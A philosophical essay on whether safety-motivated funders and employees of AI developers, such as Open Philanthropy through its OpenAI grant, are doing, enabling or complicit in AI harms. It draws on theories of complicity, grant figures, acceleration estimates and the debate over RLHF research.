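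Colombo (2018), in *The Doing/Allowing Distinction*, plausibly explains disagreement about Remove as disagreement about what would normally have happened. If the story starts with the rock in place, ready to stop the cart, John seems to do harm by taking it away. If it starts earlier, with Tom about to be hit, John seems only to allow it. People can disagree about OpenAI in the same way. To someone who thinks companies were going to race towards powerful AI anyway, the 2017 grant made little difference, but to someone who thinks a well-funded new developer was a departure from the normal course, it looks much more like an active contribution to the risk. Colombo expects agreement when a case is familiar and the moral rules are clear, and neither was true of AI funding in 2017.

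The essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* casts doubt on whether the distinction between doing and allowing harm will turn out to be deep, given how many subcategories philosophers now need. This worry is fair for the finer distinctions, such as whether a net was already in use, but less convincing for the difference between selling a dictator weapons and failing to stop him.

### The developer's own choice

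Barry and Øverland's tests work best for physical events. Woollard points out that a registrar who pronounces a couple married, or a donor who sends money by internet banking, can also be part of an intact sequence, although no energy passes from them to the result. Barry and Øverland do not try to extend their analysis to such cases. This is a serious gap when applying it to AI, because nearly all funding is sent electronically, and the analysis leaves open whether the sequence from a donor to a harmful model is intact.

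The developer's own decision is the most obvious point at which the causal chain from funding to harm might break. Open Philanthropy could pay OpenAI, but OpenAI's staff decided what to train and when to release it. In the terms of Bazargan-Forward's *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (2016), the funder is an enabling agent and the developer is an intervening agent. Philosophers have usually asked whether the intervening agent's choice makes the enabling agent's conduct less bad.

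People who help bring about a harm are sometimes clearly responsible for it even though someone else freely chose to carry it out. Barry imagines ten people voting on whether to hire a hitman to break a rival's legs. Eight vote in favour and the hitman does the job. He was free to refuse, but all eight are still responsible along with him. Blomberg's *Moral Responsibility for Another’s Free Intentional Action* compares two ways in which Stringer might bring about Mouzone's death. In one he shoots Mouzone himself, and in the other he brings about the killing through Omar, who acts freely. Blomberg argues that Omar's involvement does not in itself make Stringer any less to blame. Omar is presumably fully to blame as well, so the two men do not divide a fixed amount of blame. Likewise, a developer's blame for a harm would not in itself reduce its funder's.

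But Stringer wants Mouzone dead and the eight voters want their rival hurt, while safety-motivated supporters want to prevent the harm. For these supporters, the developer's freedom matters mainly because it makes the result harder to foresee, so it is a poor excuse when the developer does what it said it would do. Anthropic told its first investors that it would build large models, so they cannot use its decision to build them as an excuse. Open Philanthropy has a better excuse for what followed from OpenAI's move towards profit, which came two years after the grant. But that excuse is only partial, because Open Philanthropy had expected some disagreements with OpenAI's leaders and had let them spend the grant as they liked.

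The developer's choice therefore usually means that a funder does not do the harm himself, but it does not mean that he merely allows it. Whether he is complicit in the developer's wrong also depends on other factors, including what he intended.

### Five cases

If a developer's free decision breaks the causal chain, Barry and Øverland's tests give these results for five things a supporter might do:

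| Act | Is there a relevant action? | Is there a complete process from it to the harm? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an unrestricted grant | Yes | No, because the developer decides how to use the money | Enabling |
| Buying new shares | Yes | No, for the same reason | Enabling |
| Taking a capabilities job | Yes, if the work contributes to the harmful model | Possibly, if the person helped build that model | Doing or enabling |
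| Taking a safety job | Only if the work helps a harmful model get built or released | Usually not | Enabling, or no contribution |
| Declining to protest | No | No | Allowing |

An unrestricted grant is the clearest case of supplying the means for harm. A grant that pays only for safety research has a weaker link to harm, but the link may not disappear, because a developer that had already planned to pay for the research can now spend its own money on a larger model. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, so Open Philanthropy cannot say that general support was the only kind OpenAI would accept.

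Buying shares enables a developer's work only when the developer gets the money. Tallinn and FTX bought new shares in Anthropic, so their investments helped fund its work, much as a grant would. The firms that bought FTX's stake in 2024 paid the administrators of FTX's bankruptcy, not Anthropic. Those purchases might have helped Anthropic indirectly, for instance by showing other investors that its shares were easy to sell, but that is a much weaker connection to its work.

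A capabilities researcher can come closest to doing harm. Suppose an engineer helps train a model that then causes a disaster. She has built part of the dangerous thing herself, rather than giving someone else the means to build it. She contributes to the harm even though her colleagues worked on the model too. Barry says that if ten people push a boulder onto others when five would have been enough, each of the ten contributes to the deaths. But if a manager decides to release the model against the engineer's advice, his decision comes between her work and the harm, so "enabling" is the better description. "Enabling" also fits research that another company later uses to build its own model, as could have happened with the scaling laws.

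A capable model might also do things nobody told it to do. One way to think about this comes from Quinn, who imagines that you are on a train heading for a person tied to the track, and you choose not to stop it because you want to reach your destination. Quinn thinks you kill the person, because the train is acting for you. A developer that leaves a model running because it wants the results might be in a similar position, but the driverless machines in philosophers' examples are usually much simpler than a capable model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard has argued that norms and conventions that do not exist yet will partly determine how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to people who design and use machines.

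Under these tests, whether a safety researcher enables harm depends on what her work does, so her job title is a poor guide. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw and persuades the company to keep the model private has put an obstacle in the way of harm. But suppose the company is holding back a model because it sometimes insults customers. A researcher fixes this, the company releases the model, and it causes harm through another flaw that nobody noticed. She has removed an obstacle to that harm, although her job was to make the model safer. Training models on human preferences can add or remove obstacles.

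Which fact about a person is relevant is also not always obvious. In an example from Woollard, she is late to collect her children and her husband wants to know how it happened. She might have been struggling with a broken-down car or playing with a puppy. Both answers mention an action, but the relevant fact is that she did not collect them. The same difficulty arises when a safety researcher stays quiet as her company releases a dangerous model. If her work made the release possible, the relevant fact is something she did, but if her work had nothing to do with it, the relevant fact is that she did not object.

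When someone who has never had anything to do with the company declines to protest, the case is like Stayback. Ruth may be wrong to say nothing, particularly if a warning from her would work and require little sacrifice, but she is only allowing harm. Silence is more serious in a director whose job is to oversee the company. Foot noted that an actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled.

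Daniel's silence may differ from Ruth's too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who poisoned a teapot this morning, and a man will drink from it this afternoon unless she warns him. The philosopher Jason Hanna thinks she must warn him even if she could save five other people from drowning instead. Yet he does not think her duty is as strict as the duty not to kill. It would be wrong for her to drive over an unconscious stranger lying across the only road to deliver the warning, even if five people were about to drink the tea. Daniel's duty to warn is weaker than hers, because he only gave money to people who might make something dangerous. But if his money helped create the danger, he has a reason to speak up that Ruth does not have.

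## What makes a contributor complicit in someone else's wrong?

A person can contribute to a wrong without being complicit in it. A postman who delivers a ransom note in a sealed envelope helps the kidnapper, but nobody would call him an accomplice. Philosophers disagree about what else complicity requires. Christopher Kutz thinks an accomplice intends to take part in what the wrongdoer is doing. John Gardner thinks an accomplice makes a causal difference to it. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin think it is enough to knowingly do something that contributes, or could contribute, to the wrong, even if the accomplice hates what the wrongdoer is doing.

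Safety-motivated supporters knowingly helped developers, mostly did not want the danger, and often cannot tell whether their help changed anything. Whether they count as complicit therefore depends on the theory applied.

### Intending to take part

Kutz's main example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 airmen took part in the raids, which he considers inhumane and strategically worthless. The city would have burned even with one fewer crew, so each man could truthfully say that he had made no difference. Kutz thinks that each was still accountable for the firestorm. Lawford-Smith notes in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?* that Kutz drew on the testimony of men who took part and felt accountable for "an act they had performed together".

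Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, explains a contributor's complicity by their participatory intention, the intention to do one's part in something that a group does together. If you buy wine for a picnic and your friend buys cheese, each of you is doing your part, and each can say afterwards that "we" had a picnic. Kutz thinks that people share the authorship of wrongs in the same way, and that each is accountable for what the group does "independently of the actual difference" they make. The intention only establishes that someone is accountable, while how much blame they deserve, and from whom, depends on their position in the group and their relation to the victims.

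The members of the group can be complicit in the harm without wanting it. Two of Kutz's cases, which Pauer-Studer discusses in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, come close to the position of people at AI companies. In the first, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that it puts them in land mines as well as household goods. He may dislike this, but Kutz counts his continued work with the company as taking part. In the second, Miriam, a pacifist, works in a university lab on technology that the Defense Department is funding and will probably use in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

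The theory fits employees better than donors. Lawford-Smith points out that Kutz's principle covers what "we" do, and that shoppers who buy clothes from a sweatshop are not part of the "we" that runs it. A donor who also sits on a developer's board looks like a member of the group, but Daniel, who only sent money, may not be. Whether he took part in what the company did also depends on how we describe the project he meant to join. He did if the project was building powerful AI, but not if it was making AI safe and the company then did something else.

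One objection is that Kutz infers too quickly that someone who made no difference was not a cause. Suppose two people who have never met shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody caused his death. Perhaps a cause need not affect whether something happens, or perhaps it is enough to affect exactly how and when it happens, as each crew did at Dresden. On either view, the airmen were causally involved, so the case does not show that people can be complicit without being causes.

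Dropping the causal requirement also leaves a gap when people do harm without a common project. Suppose fifty trawlers empty a fishing ground that forty would have emptied anyway. Because the skippers are competing, they have no shared intention that connects them to the loss, and if no individual boat counts as a cause, nobody is responsible for it. A race between AI companies has the same structure. On Kutz's theory, someone who helps one developer may be complicit in what that developer does, but not in the race as a whole.

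Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, answers the point about how and when a wrong happens by imagining someone who gives a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of his green one. The shirt makes the murder slightly different but does not help to cause it. His critics can accept that some such differences are not causes, since they need only say that every cause makes some difference of this kind.

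In a New Zealand case that Kutz discusses, a man named Larkin overheard people at a party talking about robbing a liquor store and, by his own account, went to stand watch outside without telling them. The court found that the burglary was over before he arrived. But suppose he had come in time and the burglars had never needed his warning. He would have changed nothing about the burglary, but Kutz thinks he would still have been an accomplice, because he stood ready to help. This example is more persuasive than Dresden, because it is hard to find even a small effect that Larkin had on the crime.

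Kutz's theory may also hold people accountable for too much. In Lawford-Smith's example, Manu knows his workmates want to play rugby in the park, so he drives picnickers off the pitch by shouting, kicking their plates and spitting in their salad. On Kutz's theory, the players seem to share responsibility for this, although they never asked him to do it. Likewise, a safety researcher at an AI developer would share responsibility for whatever a colleague did to get the model finished. Lawford-Smith suggests holding Manu accountable for the game without holding the players accountable for what Manu did. The researcher would then not be responsible for her colleague's misconduct, but she would still be responsible for the model.

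### Claiming a role

People also have some choice about how they describe their own intentions, and they tend to play down their part more as things get worse. Kutz would instead infer their intentions from whatever best explains their work. Pauer-Studer thinks this still relies too much on psychology, because some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension. She looks at whether a person's professional role makes sense in the organisation where they perform it.

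Pauer-Studer's example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS's own courts. He prosecuted SS officers for corruption and for killings that nobody had authorised. In 1943 he arrested the head of the Gestapo at Auschwitz for 2,000 murders, and he also obtained a warrant against Adolf Eichmann for stealing diamonds. Morgen did not intend to take part in the SS's worst crimes, and the mass extermination of Jews shocked him when he discovered it. But he could do nothing against the men who had ordered it. After the war he spoke as if he had been an ordinary judge serving justice. She thinks he was complicit because this could not be true, since a judge's work has to aim at justice and the SS made justice impossible.

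Her general rule is that people cannot excuse themselves by appealing to their role if their organisation makes the purpose of that role impossible to fulfil. She does not conclude that everyone who works for a bad organisation is complicit, since some people stay to subvert it.

The comparison with AI is only about the form of the argument. A safety researcher may say that she is not part of the danger because her job is to make the models safe. If her managers ignore her results whenever these would delay a release, she does not have that job in practice, even if her contract says she does. If they sometimes act on her results, her description of herself is at least coherent. Most companies will make safety work harder without making it impossible, and Pauer-Studer's rule is little help in judging those cases.

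### Making a difference through someone else

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, begins with Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that the lie may come into the world, but "not through me". Gardner concludes that a wrong could not come through someone who had no effect on it. Principals and accomplices both make a difference to the world, and accomplices do so by affecting what the principal does.

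If you go away for a month and leave your small child locked in the house without food, you kill her. If you fail to stop someone else from poisoning her, the poisoner kills her and you are at most complicit. In both cases the child would have lived if you had acted differently, but in the second your failure contributes to her death by allowing another person to kill her.

Gardner thinks a contributor can cause a wrong that someone else freely chooses to commit. On his view, someone who pays a hitman causes the killing, even though the hitman might have changed his mind. Gardner treats that possibility as causally no different from the chance that the wind will change after you throw a ball. He still regards the hitman as the killer and the employer as the accomplice.

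Gardner also accepts complicity by doing nothing more readily than most people would. He thinks that preventing wrongs is everyone's business, whoever commits them, so Ruth could in principle be complicit in what a developer does merely because she failed to stop it. He expects such cases to be uncommon, because people are usually better placed to avoid their own wrongs than to prevent other people's, and so complicity often requires a more active contribution. This helps excuse Ruth, who has no influence over any AI company, but hardly excuses a director who could have voted against a release.

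Gardner thinks that you can be complicit in a wrong that would have happened without your help. If you lend a burglar your tools and they actually help her get into a house, you are complicit even if she would have got in without them. Lending the tools contributed to one burglary and prevented another, the one she would have committed without them. The two don't cancel out, because you are answerable only for the burglary committed with your tools. You can cite the prevented burglary in your defence only if you lent the tools in order to prevent it. The same condition would apply to a supporter who argues that someone worse would have taken his place.

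This reply works for tools that the burglar used, but not for help that had no effect, which Gardner regards as a failed attempt at complicity. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, describes a villain who asks other criminals for money to hire an assassin. He receives hundreds of small donations, far more than he needs, and one donor's money goes unused. On Gardner's theory she seems not to be an accomplice, although she did what the others did and only luck kept her money from the assassin.

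Bazargan-Forward would hold her liable for a different reason. The villain promised to use the money to hire an assassin, and she accepted that promise by donating. Her acceptance made him to some degree her agent, so she is liable for what he foreseeably does to keep the promise, even if her money had no effect. The agency relation is stronger when the agreement is more formal and when more is at stake.

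Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI had written terms and the stakes were extremely high, so on this view it created a fairly strong relation. But the funder would be liable only for what OpenAI foreseeably did in pursuit of their agreed purpose, and the two might disagree about what that purpose was. A developer's donors are also more likely than the villain's to have an effect, because even money that a company keeps in reserve lets it spend the rest more freely.

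### Contributing knowingly

Lepora's interest in complicity came from her work as a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* (2013), a review of the book she wrote with Goodin, recounts how a young soldier in a war-torn country asked her whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, and later wondered whether her answer had made her complicit in any rapes that followed. Goodin (2013) writes in *Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin's "On Complicity & Compromise"* that existing theories were not much help, since they mostly came from criminal lawyers thinking about "bad guys cooperating with bad guys". He and Lepora wanted to cover decent people who knowingly further a bad purpose because they see no other way to pursue a good one.

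In their view, someone is an accomplice only if she knows, or ought to know, that she is contributing to something and that it is wrong. She does not have to share the wrongdoer's purpose, and her contribution does not have to make a difference, so long as it could have. An Alabama case from 1894, which Kutz discusses, illustrates this. A judge named Tally knew that his brothers-in-law were out to kill a man, and he told a telegraph operator not to deliver a warning to the victim. Nobody could show that the warning would have saved the man, but the court thought it enough that Tally had deprived him of a single chance of life.

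Lepora and Goodin (2017), in the summary *On complicity and compromise: a précis*, separate complicity from involvement that is more serious and from involvement that is less so. People who share a plan and carry it out together are co-principals, who each bear full responsibility for the result. Members of a bank robbery gang are co-principals even if one of them only drives the car. At the other end are four ways of being associated with a wrong without contributing to it:

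- Conniving is deliberately overlooking a wrong, as when a policeman ignores a theft because the thief is his brother.
- Condoning is pardoning or forgiving it.
- Consorting is habitually spending time with wrongdoers.
- Contiguity is being close to them in a way that suggests bad character or silent approval.

Any of these becomes complicity when it contributes to a wrong. If thieves steal again because they have learned that the policeman will not report them, he is complicit in the second theft. Someone who has lunch every week with friends at an AI company is only consorting with them. Someone who forgives the company for a reckless release is only condoning it, unless the company counted on that forgiveness when it went ahead, as it might count on a respected expert's approval.

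Lepora and Goodin then assess how much blame an accomplice deserves, using four factors:

| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Badness | How bad the main wrong is |
| Responsibility | Whether the accomplice acted voluntarily, knew that she was contributing, and knew that the main act was wrong |
| Contribution | How central her help was, how close it came to the harm, whether she could reverse it, when she gave it, and what part she had in the plan |
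| Shared purpose | How far she shared the wrongdoer's aims, and how strongly they guided her |

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online guide to the book, gives their formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A bank clerk who opens the vault at gunpoint scores zero for responsibility, so his blame is zero however much he helped. Someone who does not share the wrongdoer's purpose can still deserve a great deal of blame, because the first half of the formula does not depend on shared purpose. Good intentions alone therefore do not clear safety-motivated supporters of blame.

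The formula is useful as a checklist but too crude to calculate with. Its second half leaves out badness, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose would add as much blame as sharing a murderer's. And if badness has no upper limit, the badness of human extinction would outweigh every other factor, so a receptionist at a frontier developer who knew about the danger could be rated more blameworthy than the getaway driver in a fatal robbery.

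Critics can also complain that the threshold for complicity is too low. Lawford-Smith argues that, on Lepora and Goodin's theory, many ordinary people who buy clothes from sweatshops are complicit in how the factories treat their workers. By the same reasoning, anyone who worries about AI and still pays for a chatbot is probably complicit in what its developer does. If so many people are complicit, we learn little from calling a funder who gave $30 million complicit.

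Lepora and Goodin set the threshold low on purpose. They think that someone who is complicit has a case to answer, and that noticing this early makes it harder to drift into something worse. The person may have a good answer. Oskar Schindler contributed to the Nazi war effort while he protected more than a thousand Jews, and Lepora and Goodin write that complicity "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation". Shue (2017) accepts in *Complicity and torture* that this is sometimes true. This is a fair defence of a low threshold, but it means that the real argument about supporters begins only after everyone has agreed that they are complicit.

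### The legal test

Courts apply a stricter test. American criminal law usually requires an accomplice to want the crime to succeed, whereas English law, as Kutz described it in 2007, required only that the accomplice know the help would tend to assist the crime. Civil claims against companies often depend on whether they knowingly gave substantial assistance. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man who died in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their platforms. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the same services to everyone and had not consciously taken part in the attack. In 2025 it also rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to traffickers, because supplying the whole trade while knowing that some dealers would break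 the law was not enough. A funder who chooses one developer and gives it a large grant is more closely connected to its conduct than those companies were to the attack or the illegal sales. But aiding a developer is unlawful only if the developer commits a crime or a civil wrong, and building a dangerous model may be neither.

### Two employees

Priya and Leo work for the same frontier developer. Priya is a safety researcher who looks for dangerous behaviour in new models and tries to correct it. Leo is a capabilities engineer who finds ways to train more powerful models for the same money. Both believe these models could lead to a catastrophe. Suppose the company wrongs people by releasing its next model. The model includes Leo's improvements, and managers approved its release once Priya had fixed a fault that was delaying it.

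On Kutz's theory, both are complicit. Leo intended to do his part in building the model, and it does not matter whether another engineer would have done the same work. Priya's testing was a stage in getting the model released, even if she only wanted to make it safer. Kutz likewise did not accept Miriam's defense that she only worked in the lab. Priya's motives might affect how much people should blame her, but she still took part.

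Gardner would also find that both contributed. The model would have been weaker without Leo, and without Priya the company would have released it later or not at all. But he would hear some of their reasons before deciding whether to call them accomplices. Priya could say she took the job to prevent a worse release. Leo might say he joined to help a careful company stay ahead of reckless ones, if that was his reason. Neither could use such a reason if it occurred to them only afterwards.

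Lepora and Goodin's factors separate Leo and Priya more clearly. Both acted voluntarily and knew what they were contributing to, so they score as high as anyone for responsibility. Their fears make them more responsible, since a colleague with good grounds for thinking the model harmless would be less so. But Leo's contribution was more central than Priya's, and he may share more of the company's purpose. Invented scores between 0 and 1 can illustrate the difference, with badness and responsibility set at 1 for both. If Leo scores 0.6 for contribution and 0.2 for shared purpose, his blame is 0.8. If Priya scores 0.1 and 0, hers is 0.1.

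Leo might even be a co-principal. The online guide to Lepora and Goodin's book classifies consultants who install a tracking database for an oppressive regime as co-principals, but a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm as a mere contributor. Leo is like the consultants if he has made the company's plan his own, and more like the researcher if he supplies a technique and leaves the plan to others.

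The theories come apart further if we change what happened to their work:

| What happened | Kutz | Gardner | Lepora and Goodin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The released model includes Leo's improvements | Complicit | Complicit, unless he can justify it | Complicit, or a co-principal if he shares the plan |
| The company drops Leo's improvements before training the model | Complicit | Not complicit, because his help had no effect | Complicit, because his help could have had an effect |
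| Priya's repair allows the release | Complicit | Complicit, unless she can justify it | Complicit, but less to blame than Leo |
| Managers ignore Priya's tests and release the model anyway | Probably complicit, because she took part in the process | Not complicit through the tests, because they had no effect | Complicit only if the tests could have helped the release |

Pauer-Studer would worry most about the last row, because Priya would be describing herself as the person who keeps the models safe when her company did not let her do that.

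Suppose instead that Priya's presence does prevent something worse. Gardner might then decide that she was not an accomplice. Lepora and Goodin would say that she was complicit and was right to be, because they hold in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that contributing to a wrong is still wrong in itself, even when it is the right thing to do. On their view, Priya could have good reason to keep her job and still owe something afterwards to the people her work helped to endanger.

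## Did the support make a difference, and does it matter if others would have given it?

Open Philanthropy's grant covered about a third of OpenAI's spending in 2017, but it may have made little difference, since OpenAI might have found the money elsewhere. The safety-motivated people who worked at OpenAI probably had a larger effect, because skilled researchers were harder to replace than money. But even an easily replaceable supporter may be responsible for their contribution.

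### The size of the grant

OpenAI received $33.2 million in donations in 2017 and spent $28.7 million, according to the tax filings summarised in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. One critic of the grant used a figure that implied somewhat higher spending, of $32 million. If Open Philanthropy paid its first $10 million that year, it supplied 30% of the donations, enough to cover 35% of the spending, or about four months of work.

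OpenAI had few reserves at the time. It began 2017 with $2.6 million in net assets and ended it with $7.1 million. With the same spending and $10 million less in donations, it would have finished the year almost $3 million short.

Donations to OpenAI from 2016 to 2019 came to $130.5 million, a little below the Chronicle of Philanthropy's figure, and the full grant still made up just over a fifth of the total. But the grant soon mattered less to OpenAI's budget. In 2018 OpenAI spent $51.5 million, so $10 million of the grant covered only 19%. Commercial investors then arrived, and Microsoft put in $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, more than 400 times the grant, according to a lawyer for Elon Musk quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

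The filings show that the grant was a significant sum for OpenAI, though some people doubted from the start that OpenAI wanted it for the money. Hoffman (2017) calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, namely the public backing of a funder known for worrying about AI. OpenAI may well have wanted that backing too.

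### What would have happened without it

Someone on Open Philanthropy's side later reviewed messages from 2016, discussed them with Holden Karnofsky, and saw essentially no chance that OpenAI would have failed to get started without the grant. They thought OpenAI would most likely have run low on money sooner, and so would have raised its next round and set up its for-profit company before 2019. The other early donors might also have given more. On this account, the grant did not speed OpenAI up and may have slowed it by delaying commercial investment.

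The early donors' promises are weak evidence that others would have given the support. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* recounts that OpenAI announced at its launch that Musk had committed to eventually giving as much as $1 billion. His own lawyer puts the amount he gave at $38 million. The 2018 filing is better evidence, because donations rose by half that year even though Musk left the board in February, so OpenAI was able to find other donors.

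However, OpenAI wanted all the money it could get. When Musk left, OpenAI announced that it was looking for more funders because it planned to spend much more on staff and computing power. It would probably have approached the other donors whether or not it had Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year. Their money would then have come on top of the grant, so the grant would have paid for extra work.

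The difference that extra work makes depends on how research succeeds. Suppose each $1 million buys one experiment, with a 1% chance of a breakthrough. With $100 million from other donors, OpenAI has a 63% chance of at least one breakthrough, and another $30 million raises this to 73%. If OpenAI could have raised $1 billion anyway, the extra $30 million would make almost no difference. Real research depends less on luck than this, since good researchers learn from failed experiments, but the example shows why the same grant could matter a great deal to a small organisation and hardly at all to a rich one.

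Critics have also asked why OpenAI would give Open Philanthropy a board seat if it could have got equally good funding without doing so. People on Open Philanthropy's side replied that young organisations often give seats to large funders, and that Sam Altman, an OpenAI co-founder who later ran it, had offered the seat without pressing Open Philanthropy to take it. This explanation is plausible, but the people giving it have an interest in the answer.

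Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also set some useful precedents and was probably more interested in the dangers than whatever company would have taken its place. He added that the grant should be judged separately from OpenAI as a whole, since much of its purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in early decisions.

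### What a day of acceleration might cost

The argument against the grant is that, because the stakes are so high, even a tiny acceleration could outweigh anything a board member achieved. Remmelt (2023), in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, put the question to an online forum. Nick Laing replied that the grant could be strongly harmful on balance even if it sped up the race by 0.001%. Ryan Greenblatt answered that this would be an excellent trade if the grant also made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, although he thought the true acceleration was much larger than 0.001%. Laing then suggested that a 0.1% acceleration might do more harm than the 5% did good, but said he could easily change his mind.

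These percentages are easier to judge as lengths of time. If transformative AI was 20 years away in 2017, 0.001% of the wait was under two hours, and 0.1% was about a week.

An invented number for the danger of each day makes it possible to compare the two sides. Suppose that bringing advanced AI forward by one day raises the chance of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

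8,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 80,000.

The 80,000 deaths are an expected value. The day almost certainly makes no difference, but there is a very small chance that it kills everyone.

To offset the risk added by the grant, the board seat has to lower the chance of extinction by at least as much as the money increased it. If the grant brought AI forward by *d* days and each day of acceleration adds *k* to the risk, the seat must reduce the risk by at least *d* × *k*. For one day, this is 0.001 percentage points, which is only a ten-thousandth of the total risk for someone who puts that total at 10%.

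| Effect of the money | Risk added by each day (percentage points) | Expected deaths | Reduction needed from the board seat (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because others would have paid | Any | 0 | None |
| Two hours sooner | 0.001 | About 6,700 | About 0.00008 |
| One day sooner | 0.0001 | 8,000 | 0.0001 |
| One day sooner | 0.001 | 80,000 | 0.001 |
| One day sooner | 0.01 | 800,000 | 0.01 |
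| One week sooner | 0.001 | 560,000 | 0.007 |
| One day later | 0.001 | 80,000 fewer | None |

A risk of 0.001 percentage points a day is not an excessive estimate for people who already think AI is very dangerous. It implies that an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of extinction by about a third of a percentage point. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, and thinks a year would remove a tenth of it, would get a daily figure nearly three times as high.

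The number of days is harder to estimate, but an argument in the comments on Paul Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* gives a rough guide. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought very advanced AI one to four weeks closer, while his main critic guessed eight to sixteen. Both thought it plausible that the release had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. The grant was 0.3% as large, which would scale down to between half an hour and eight hours. But a dollar presumably had more effect in 2017, when far less money was going into this research. If it had ten times the effect, the range becomes five hours to a little over three days. One day is therefore a reasonable guess if nobody would have replaced the money, but the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

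Suppose OpenAI had a 20% chance of building the decisive system, the board seat then had a 1% chance of changing a crucial decision, and that change would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Multiplying these gives a reduction of 0.002 percentage points, twice the reduction needed to make up for a day. If the chance of changing the decision was only 0.2%, the reduction would fall well short. People with quite similar views about AI could therefore disagree about whether the grant was a good idea, and nothing known in 2017 would have settled it.

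Karnofsky has since given a reason to think that each lost day mattered less. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that slowing AI ten or twenty years earlier would have been less valuable than slowing it now, because people were not doing much with the extra time. This is right if safety research mostly follows AI progress, since slower progress would also have slowed safety research. But if the number of safety researchers was growing every year anyway, speeding AI up by a day in 2017 removes a day from the end of the time left to prepare for advanced AI, when many more people are working on the problem.

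The calculation also leaves out the benefits of getting AI sooner. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could end most deaths from ageing and disease, as Nick Bostrom assumes, getting it a day earlier could save more people now alive than the 80,000 it puts at risk. Counting future generations would weigh strongly against speeding up AI, because they would never exist if humanity died out, while getting a cure a day later would make little difference to them.

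### Replacing people

Greenblatt thought that the $30 million mattered far less than the OpenAI staff who shared the funders' concerns. He guessed that these staff had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, and admitted that most people he talked to would give a lower estimate. At the invented risk of 0.001 percentage points a day, six months comes to about 15 million expected deaths and three years to about 88 million. The grant did not cause most of these people to work at OpenAI, so Open Philanthropy could be responsible for only a small part of that effect.

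Whether any one of them sped up AI development depends on what would have happened if he had said no. Suppose an engineer's work at a developer would bring AI forward by ten days, and the next candidate's would bring it forward by nine. If she would otherwise work outside AI, the engineer adds only one day by taking the job. But suppose she would otherwise work for a rival and bring AI forward by four days there. If he takes the job, the two of them contribute fourteen days. If he refuses it and leaves the field, she takes his place and contributes nine. Taking the job then adds five days, because the industry has one more good engineer.

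The gap between candidates also depends on how rare the skill is. In 2016 OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, $1.9 million, or 17% of its spending that year. It would be unlikely to have paid him that much if many people could have done his job. The researchers who accepted Greg Brockman's low offers were also hard to replace, since few equally good people would have worked for that pay without caring about the mission. A developer can replace someone with common programming skills much more easily, especially once it is rich enough to outbid other employers.

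By 2025, Karnofsky thought even the whole group was largely replaceable. If everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, he expected progress to slow only slightly, because others would take the investment and much of the talent. He wanted AI to progress more slowly but thought slowing it this way would do more harm than good. He said the effect would have been larger ten years earlier, though still moderate. He also reminded listeners that he is not neutral, because of his ties to Anthropic. No study has measured how far other candidates would have made up for a mass refusal, so both his estimate and Greenblatt's are informed guesses.

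Replaceability reduces the credit for good work as well as the blame for bad work. A safety researcher who says that another engineer would have done the harmful part of her job should also ask whether another researcher would have done the useful part. Christiano's critic complained that defenders of safety work at OpenAI had said both that others would have done it anyway and that it was valuable because it might not have happened otherwise. Both claims can be true only if they refer to different parts of the work, or if the researchers got it done sooner and the extra time was useful.

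### Training models on human feedback

This dispute was about reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the main method for training models on human preferences. People compare answers, a model learns which ones they prefer, and developers use that model's ratings to train the chatbot. This training makes the chatbot both better behaved and easier to sell.

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. He saw RLHF as a first step. Its obvious weakness is that people cannot reliably judge work they do not understand, so he wanted to develop methods in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. He argued that researchers could not study these methods properly until a basic version of RLHF worked. He also thought that leaving models badly behaved in the hope that fewer people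 would buy them was a poor way to slow AI down. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

His critic thought RLHF had done much more than that. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and the critic said RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had been available since 2020. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved and that ChatGPT was much easier to use. He thought OpenAI could have had nearly the same success by training the model to imitate examples of good conversations.

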